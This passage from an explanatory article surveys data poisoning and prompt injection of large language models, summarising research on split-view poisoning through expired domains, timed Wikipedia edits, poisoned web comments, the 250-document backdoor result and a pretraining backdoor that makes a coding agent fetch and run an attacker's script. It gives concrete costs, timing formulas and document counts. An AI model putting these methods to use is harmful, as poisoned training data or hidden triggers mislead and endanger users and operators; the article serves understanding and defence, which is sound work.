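# Data poisoning and prompt manipulation of large language models, and how wider deployment affects their frequency

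## What a language model learns from, what it reads, and where an attacker can reach it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then trained further to follow instructions. Chatbots, coding assistants and a growing amount of office and hospital software run on LLMs. Outsiders can tamper with these models in two main ways. In data poisoning, an attacker places content in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's.

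Data poisoning and prompt manipulation are possible because a model takes in text from very many people, most of them unknown to the organisation that runs it. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model on text from the web, a medical software vendor adapts it, and a hospital installs the result as an assistant that answers doctors' questions and drafts letters from patient records.

### Training

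Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, and it runs mostly on text that developers collect from the web. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. Training thus lowers the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the data. This sum doesn't depend on who wrote the text or whether it is true, so a planted web page changes the weights by the same rule as a medical textbook, unless the developer filters the page out or counts it less in training.

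Training sets are too large for anyone to read in full. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. To collect that much text, developers scrape many sources, and anyone whose page the crawler collects has written part of the training set. An attacker can do this without an account with the developer or any knowledge of the model. The poison rate is the attacker's share of the data, measured in tokens or documents. In a set of 11 trillion tokens, a thousand planted pages of 1,100 tokens each would give a poison rate of one in ten million.

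Even a small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is attacker-chosen behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a string, a topic or a situation. Without it, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Fewer people can contribute to this data than to pretraining data. They include contractors, people who write public example sets, and users whose ratings or conversations the developer collects. In the imaginary case, the vendor then fine-tunes the model again on clinical text, so whoever wrote or assembled that text also contributes.

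*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers who target fine-tuning by their access. Most research assumes an attacker who can add examples to the fine-tuning data but cannot change the weights. Other attackers can edit the weights directly. An attacker can also publish a doctored adapter, a small file of extra weights that other people download and merge into their own copy of a model, or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service and observe how the tuned model responds. The survey also describes how triggers have changed, from single tokens to long text templates, themes and cues that work across languages. A filter that looks for odd strings would miss several of these triggers.

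An attacker's access also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, an outsider has to break in to alter them. If it publishes the weights, anyone can modify a copy and offer it for download, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. Attackers can also use published weights to search for effective attack text on their own computers, and some of this text also works on models whose weights are secret.

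### Use

Once the hospital switches the assistant on, the weights normally stay fixed, and an attacker reaches the model through its input. The software assembles this input into one long sequence of tokens. The sequence usually begins with the system prompt, in which the vendor or the hospital describes the assistant's job and its limits. The user's message and the conversation so far come next. Many systems also use retrieval, which fetches documents from a search engine or document store and adds them to the input before the model answers.

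If the hospital connects the model to tools that can send messages, run programs or change records, the assistant is an agent. An agent works in a loop in which the surrounding software sends the input to the model, runs the tool specified in the output, and adds the result to the next input. A referral letter that the agent opens in one step can therefore affect which record it changes in the next.

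Only the vendor and hospital staff should be able to write the system prompt. Doctors write the user messages, and so do patients if the hospital offers the assistant on its patient portal. A user may be the attacker and try a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get the model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

Retrieved documents and tool results have far more authors. The assistant may open guidelines, journal articles, letters from other clinics, forms that patients filled in and, with web search on, almost any public page. Prompt injection that arrives in such content is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker is a third party who may never use the hospital's system directly, and the person harmed is often the doctor using it or the patient. A planted document can do harm even if it contains no instructions, for example when the model repeats a forged dosing guideline.

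A model that accepts images gives an attacker more ways to reach it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that each added type of input brings its own weaknesses, and that signals which look harmless separately can trigger harmful behaviour in combination. In a hospital, an attack could come through scanned letters and medical images as well as typed text.

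### Changing the weights or changing the input

A US government request for information about the security of AI agents, published in the Federal Register (2026), separates attacks at training time from attacks at inference time, when the model produces its output. The same distinction applies to the imaginary case. The access labels in the table come from NIST.

| Where the text enters | Who can write it | Access needed | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
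|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose pages the crawler collects | Training data control | Weights | Until the developer repairs or replaces the model | Users of every product built on the model |
| Fine-tuning data | Contractors, raters, dataset authors, sometimes users | Training data control | Weights | Until someone repairs or replaces the tuned version | Users of that version |
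| Model file or adapter | Whoever publishes or can alter the file | Model control | Weights | As long as the file stays in use | Everyone who installs it, and their users |
| User message | The user | Query access | Input | Usually one conversation | Usually that conversation |
| Document, web page or tool result | The author of the content | Resource control | Input | As long as the system can retrieve it | Anyone whose request brings it up |

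Poisoning is slow, and both the attacker and the victim find it hard to correct. The attacker has to wait for a training run, cannot be sure that the text got through the filters, and cannot revise it afterwards. If the poisoning works, deleting the original page does not undo it, because the effect is already in the model's weights. It can also affect many products, because many are built on the same few pretrained models. An injected document works as soon as a system reads it, and the attacker can test and rewrite it within minutes, but removing the document usually ends the attack.

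An attack on the input can outlast the session if the agent keeps notes between sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers partly by how long an attack lasts: one call to the model, one session, several sessions, or as long as the payload stays in the weights or training data. In one scenario, an agent retrieves a crafted document during a routine web search, stores something from it in long-term memory, and behaves differently weeks later in an unrelated session, although the model's weights have not changed. As of April 2026, only six papers in Chu's collection covered attacks or defences involving agent memory across sessions.

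Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data or the general design. For a hospital that rents its model from a large company, an attack that needs only black-box access is a more direct threat than one that needs white-box access.

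### What an attack success rate means

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This figure means little unless they also state how they count attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

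For p = 0.02, the result depends heavily on k:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 32 | 48% |
| 100 | 87% |

For the same model with the same defence, a developer could report a 2% chance of success per attempt and a critic a 48% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, and both would be right. The attempts can also be spread across targets. An attacker who sends one malicious letter to each of 32 hospitals, with an independent 2% chance at each, has roughly an even chance of getting into at least one.

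Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the formula can predict a success rate that is too high or too low. If attacks always succeed in two of a test's 100 scenarios and never in the other 98, the success rate is 2% after one attempt at each scenario and still 2% after 32. But a person who studies each failure and changes the text can do better than the formula predicts. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or searches for against the particular defence being tested. A low success rate for fixed, published attack texts gives little assurance that the defence will stop an adaptive attack.

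### Where the terms come from

Data poisoning is older than LLMs. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a type of classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. The attacker adds a training point and searches for the position that raises the classifier's error most. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single such point raised the error to between 15% and 20% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The method required full knowledge of the learning algorithm and its training data, which someone planting a web page does not have.

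The aim was also different. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes it as making the classifier get as many cases wrong as possible. The system's owner would probably notice the errors, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact. The paper also warned that systems retrained on data they collect in operation are exposed to poisoning, which applies equally to LLMs trained on users' conversations.

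On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of an attack on OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompt asked the model to translate a text, but the text contained an instruction to output something else, and the model followed that instruction. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste a visitor's input straight into a database command, so that the input can become part of the command. Within days, people were using prompt injection on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot.

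Database programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on their current architecture. Language models still receive instructions and data through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues attribute many security weaknesses in LLM applications to this.

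Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in 2023. In Goodside's examples, someone had to type the hostile text into the prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in a web page or an email and waits for an LLM application to fetch it, so they no longer need access to the application.

### The NIST and OWASP classifications

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy was published in March 2025, and NIST's website still listed that edition in early December 2026. The taxonomy first separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. For generative AI, the main attack classes are supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. Supply chain attacks include data poisoning and model poisoning. Jailbreaks are direct prompting attacks because the user carries them out.

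Attacks can also be divided by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability might stop the hospital assistant from searching records. One on integrity might make it summarise a record wrongly, and one on privacy might make it send the record to a stranger. NIST adds a goal specific to generative AI, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. One technique can serve several goals, so NIST's index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

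OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose ranked lists tell software teams what to fix first. OWASP (2026) published the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August 2026. The order, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more permissions or autonomy than the job requires)
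4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the layer behind retrieval and agent memory)
10. Improper output handling

The list includes both ways into a system and the damage that follows. For example, a letter containing injected instructions (first on the list) might make an agent with too many permissions (third) reveal a patient's record (second). OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for agents.

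OWASP's 2026 ranking of LLM risks gives practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents the rest, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the security vendor Invicti. Prompt injection ranks first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to block it, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because the databases miss most attacks, or because prompt injection is less common than practitioners believe. Its first place is therefore stronger evidence of expert concern than of frequency.

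The two schemes also use "poisoning" differently. NIST treats planting a document in the store that a retrieval system searches as a technique of indirect prompt injection. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the previous edition of OWASP's list, counted tampering with training data or embeddings (the numerical form in which such stores commonly index text) as data poisoning. A forged guideline in a hospital's document store could therefore count as an injection in one tally and as poisoning in another, even though the model's weights are untouched.

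## How an outsider gets text into pretraining data

The simplest way to get text into pretraining data is to publish a web page and wait for a crawler to collect it. Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new crawl of the web about once a month. It supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. But the crawler may never visit a new page on an obscure site, so an attacker may prefer to add text to pages that developers already collect.

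### Buying expired domains

Collections of captioned images, which developers use to train models that handle both pictures and text, can contain billions of images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from distributing the images themselves. They publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites, often years later. If a site's domain name has lapsed by then, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at the old address.

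*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Collecting the data for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so when it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

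The researchers bought six expired domains from each of the datasets they studied and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for images that had changed after a domain changed hands, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does. Six of the datasets now publish hashes of their images, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download program that discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Sites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes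 the hash. The maintainers of LAION-400M therefore made the check optional, and three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.

Split-view poisoning matters less for text because Common Crawl stores copies of the pages it collects. Buying a domain afterwards doesn't change the stored copy, although the new owner's pages could enter a later crawl.

### Timing edits to Wikipedia

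Nearly every large training set includes Wikipedia, and many developers give it extra weight. Anyone can edit it, though volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes. But developers train on downloaded snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. A malicious edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues called this attack frontrunning.

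In 2022, the snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each worked through its own range of articles in a fixed order. A given article therefore came up after about the same delay every time, and an attacker could predict when:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, t′₀ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is the time at which the previous one reached the article. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. In the edit history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they examined, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias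 were often more exposed because their snapshots ran faster and more predictably.

Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive IP addresses to stop anyone from reaching these totals. But an attacker targeting one drug or company would need to edit only a few articles.

They proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. On English Wikipedia, volunteers had reverted about half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so even a day's delay would keep most of them out. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has adopted neither proposal, but in January 2026 it dropped the mid-month snapshot and began publishing a new type of export, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*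 (2026). The new export draws on a table of current article text that updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). Predicting an article's place in the queue therefore probably wouldn't help an attacker poison the new files. However, the old system still produces its main file of articles, and the monthly schedule is public.

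Timing matters only for edits that other editors will revert, because an edit that looks legitimate and stays in an article enters every later snapshot. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits by a group of animal-welfare advocates that includes one of the three researchers. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules, so this was advocacy, not an attack. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on the edited passages and an equal number of unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage had affected the model's predictions. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare were all the group's edits. This is weak evidence about pretraining, because the edits made up half of the training data and the other passages were about different subjects.

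### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a pretraining dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could poison data from the rest of the web by posting in public comment sections. They assumed that the attacker uses software to post comments on many sites, has no access to the developer's systems, and doesn't know which pages the crawler will collect.

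Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that an attempt on a random page puts poisoned text into the final training set:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that the page has a place to post a comment. P(captured) is the chance that the comment remains after software converts the stored page to plain text, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the resulting text passes the developer's filters. Each of the last two probabilities is conditional on success at the previous step.

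To measure the first probability, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the same text extractor and filters that the makers of Dolma 3 used. The extractor kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. So

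P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Most of the losses come from the first step and the filters:

| Step | What it removes | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a comment section | Pages with no comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction | Menus, boilerplate and some comments | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | Blocked addresses, pages of unsuitable length, odd word lengths, too many symbols, repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
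| Language filter | Pages that don't appear to be in English | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality filter | Pages with a low score for their topic | 47.1% | 134 |

The language filter passes text only if a small classifier assigns it a probability above 65% of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. The quality filter is another classifier, with a different passing score for each topic. Graf and colleagues also ran a filter for duplicate documents, which did not change the result.

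To get n poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker has to try about n / P(include) pages. Other researchers have found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, which would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of these pages have no comment section and the attacker's software can skip them, so the attacker has to post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

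Getting 6,300 comments onto real sites could be harder than the formula implies. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that didn't require an account. An attacker who used only those forms would have to search about 820,000 pages to place 6,300 comments. Spam filters and moderators would also delete some comments before the crawler arrived, which the formula doesn't account for. If they deleted nine in ten, the attacker would have to post about 63,000.

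But an attacker can choose which pages to target rather than pick them at random. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword the comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had survived, but survival did not significantly improve. Choosing well-written English pages would probably help an attacker more than rewording the comment.

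Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. However, to poison that many, an attacker would have to post on every page with comments in the crawl.

### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues applied HALFLIFE to programmatic advertisements and found that the text in them never reaches the training data. Ad networks place these advertisements on sites automatically, usually without the site owner approving each one, which makes advertising look like an easier way to put text on other people's pages.

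Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. At that point an advertisement is an empty slot with a script that starts an auction when someone opens the page in a browser. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame showing a separate document from the advertising company's server. Browsers keep the contents of such a frame apart from the page around it, so the advertisement was missing from the page's text. Another 5.6% of the slots put text directly into the page, but that text was either Google's own topic suggestions or stray program code. The researchers left out sponsored articles, which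 the publisher places in the page itself and a crawler could read like any other article.

### What survives when developers rewrite web text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see what this does to poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested the four kinds of attack from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024):

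| Attack | What the poisoned text teaches | What the researchers looked for | Share of documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Instruction extraction | Repeat earlier instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak | Answer harmful requests after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
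| Jailbreak | Answer harmful requests after a trigger | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one company or product to another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing removes strings that look like mistakes and keeps statements that make sense. It usually broke the jailbreak attack's backdoor by deleting the trigger, but it left most of the harmful answers in the data. Other triggers the researchers tried survived at similar or lower rates. A false claim in ordinary prose, such as a comment that one vaccine is safer than another, survived about two-thirds of the time.

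This weakens the case for treating 250 documents as the number an attacker needs. That number comes from experiments with backdoors, and a developer who rewrites its data would remove most triggers of the kind tested here. Plain claims are much more likely to survive rewriting, but an attacker may need a different number of documents to change what a model says about a subject. Graf and colleagues trained models on such claims to measure that effect separately.

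### How much the result depends on the filters

Graf and colleagues posted only on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, because posting on real websites might have harmed the sites or their users. On its default settings, WordPress accepted comments without an account, and the comments came through text extraction. The filters are a larger source of uncertainty, because the 5.5% figure applies to Dolma 3 and the companies behind the most widely used models don't publish their filters.

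Open datasets already differ widely in how much poisoned text their filters let through. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the filters of four datasets and tested them on text from a service that opponents of AI run to feed errors to crawlers. DCLM's filters let through 0.1% of this text, FineWeb's 13.0%, and those of an older dataset, C4, 50.8%. The filters checked the form of the text, not whether it was true. A rule that most words must contain a letter caused most of the rejections, and it removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. The fourth dataset's filters let through 93.6% of the service's computer code and 95.0% of real code, although two-thirds of the service's code samples that the researchers checked by hand contained errors.

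C4's filters also passed far more ordinary web pages than DCLM's, 15.3% compared with 0.2%. If these figures replace the 5.5% in the HALFLIFE formula, the number of pages an attacker must try to get 250 documents included falls from 190,000 to about 67,000 for C4 and rises to about 5 million for DCLM. These figures are rough because the two teams used different samples, but they show that the 190,000 estimate could be far off for a developer whose filters are unknown.

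Zhang and colleagues also found a case in FineWeb, a dataset that developers actually use. They searched two of the crawls behind it, more than 443 million documents in all, for pages from a site that generates endless nonsense to trap crawlers. Common Crawl had stored 36 of the site's pages in those two crawls, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. In the simulation, FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of the site's stored pages, so about one page in 36 would be expected to pass.

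## What poisoned pretraining data does to a model

Poisoned documents that get past the filters are mixed with billions or trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Experiments since 2025 suggest that for some simple backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data, so larger training sets may not make these attacks much harder. Other behaviours seem to need far more poisoned documents, and later training can remove some of what the model learned from them.

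### How a model learns a rare association

Each token in the training data changes the model's weights by an amount that depends on how badly the model predicted it. The model computes a score for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If it gave the actual next token probability P, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − P. A token with almost no probability therefore gets nearly ten times the push of a token with P = 0.9.

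A model initially assigns almost no probability to random characters after an unfamiliar trigger, so training on a poisoned document changes its weights substantially, and every other poisoned document changes them in the same direction. Ordinary text would counteract this directly only if it contained the trigger followed by something else, and an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary text doesn't contain. Clean documents can still weaken the association indirectly, because they change the same weights. An attacker planting a false claim about a well-known company lacks this advantage, since the training set probably contains many other pages about that company.

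A small amount of poison also does little harm to the model's ordinary predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, begin with a simple argument for this. Suppose that training on clean data has reached the weights θ₀ with the lowest loss. The slope of the loss is zero there, so small movements away from θ₀ cost very little. If a share ε of poison moves the weights to θ_ε, a distance proportional to ε, the loss on clean text rises only with the square of ε:

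L(θ_ε) − L(θ₀) ≈ kε²

Here k depends on the model and the poison. Cutting the share of poison tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold.

Real models did not follow this rule exactly. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included a trigger followed by gibberish or French. They measured perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the typical probability the model gives the correct next token. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was close to Cεᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length.

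To explain such exponents, they solved a simplified linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The exponent depends on how many clean examples bear on each feature. If there are many, they dilute the poison, and the damage scales as ε^(2 − 2/q), where q is larger when extreme examples are rarer. If there are few, they can't outweigh even one poisoned example, and the damage scales as ε^(q/(q + 2)). For q = 2, the exponents are 1 and ½, so removing 99% of the poison would remove 99% of the damage in the first case but only 90% in the second.

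A trigger that never occurs in clean text resembles a feature with no clean examples. This is only an analogy, because Halder and colleagues measured damage to ordinary predictions, not the success of an attack. Their formulas are also exact only for the simplified model.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget, so the smallest models were trained on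 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and ran each combination three times. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, which can be measured during pretraining, before the model can follow instructions.

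The researchers had the models continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was just as effective on the largest models, even though the poisoned share was 22 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of each size.

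Souly and colleagues then tried a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through. When they varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. The researchers suspect the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. Poisoned documents scattered across the web would rarely share a batch, so this would hardly hinder a real attacker.

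The count also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They fitted a formula for the attack success rate (ASR) with n training examples, β of them poisoned:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results. In a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to switch the model to German with more than 80% success, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

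The required number of poisoned examples is nearly constant only while other settings stay the same. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo test, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its earlier value. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

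Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they warn that more complex behaviours may need more data. In a small simulation of post-training, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the German backdoor almost disappeared. But these examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to match it.

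### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through a complete training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then turned each model into an agent that works by writing command-line commands. The post-training data was all clean and consisted of about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

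When the trigger appears, the agent is supposed to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so one memorised command is enough for many different attacks.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is a fake chat transcript in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration is an ordinary-looking document that states the rule as a fact. For example, a note about a software change states that a certain file path now triggers the command as an installation step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the documents, which covered 10,000 technical topics.

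They also compared two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". A request from someone at the targeted company could easily include such a path, so the attacker would not have to plant anything once the agent was in use.

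With declarations, the results after all post-training were:

| Trigger | Weights | Success per attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts | Range of the 32-attempt figure over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
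| Rare | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

Success rose with size for both triggers, although runs that differed only in their random seed gave very different results. The backdoor also evidently worked repeatedly on some prompts and almost never on others. In one run of the 4-billion-weight model with the rare trigger, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts had been independent, 73% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did.

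The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues tested them on different tasks. The prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. For the rare trigger, the researchers used routine jobs such as checking files, and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The control prompts, which had no trigger, were also routine jobs, so they don't show how often a poisoned agent would run the command when setting up software at some other path. Agents trained without poison never produced the command.

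Declarations worked much better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% over 32 attempts with the ordinary trigger at the largest size and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites the reply patterns taught by demonstrations but not the supposed facts taught by declarations. They did not test this explanation separately. Greater variety may also have helped, since the declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20.

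Clean post-training made the backdoor more visible. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format. It rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning and hardly changed in the two later stages. The rate was almost identical for file paths from the poisoned data and new ones, so the model had learned the general pattern.

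The poisoning did not show up in ordinary tests. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts at the routine jobs without a trigger.

### Counting documents, tokens and shares

At a poison rate of 0.1%, each of Hu and colleagues' models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 100 million of which were poisoned. Neither the number nor the share of poison tokens changed with model size, so these runs can't show which one matters. The researchers also ran smaller tests, each only once, with different amounts of poison and training data. The table compares some of these results with those of Souly and colleagues. The percentages in its last column are for at least one success in 32 attempts.

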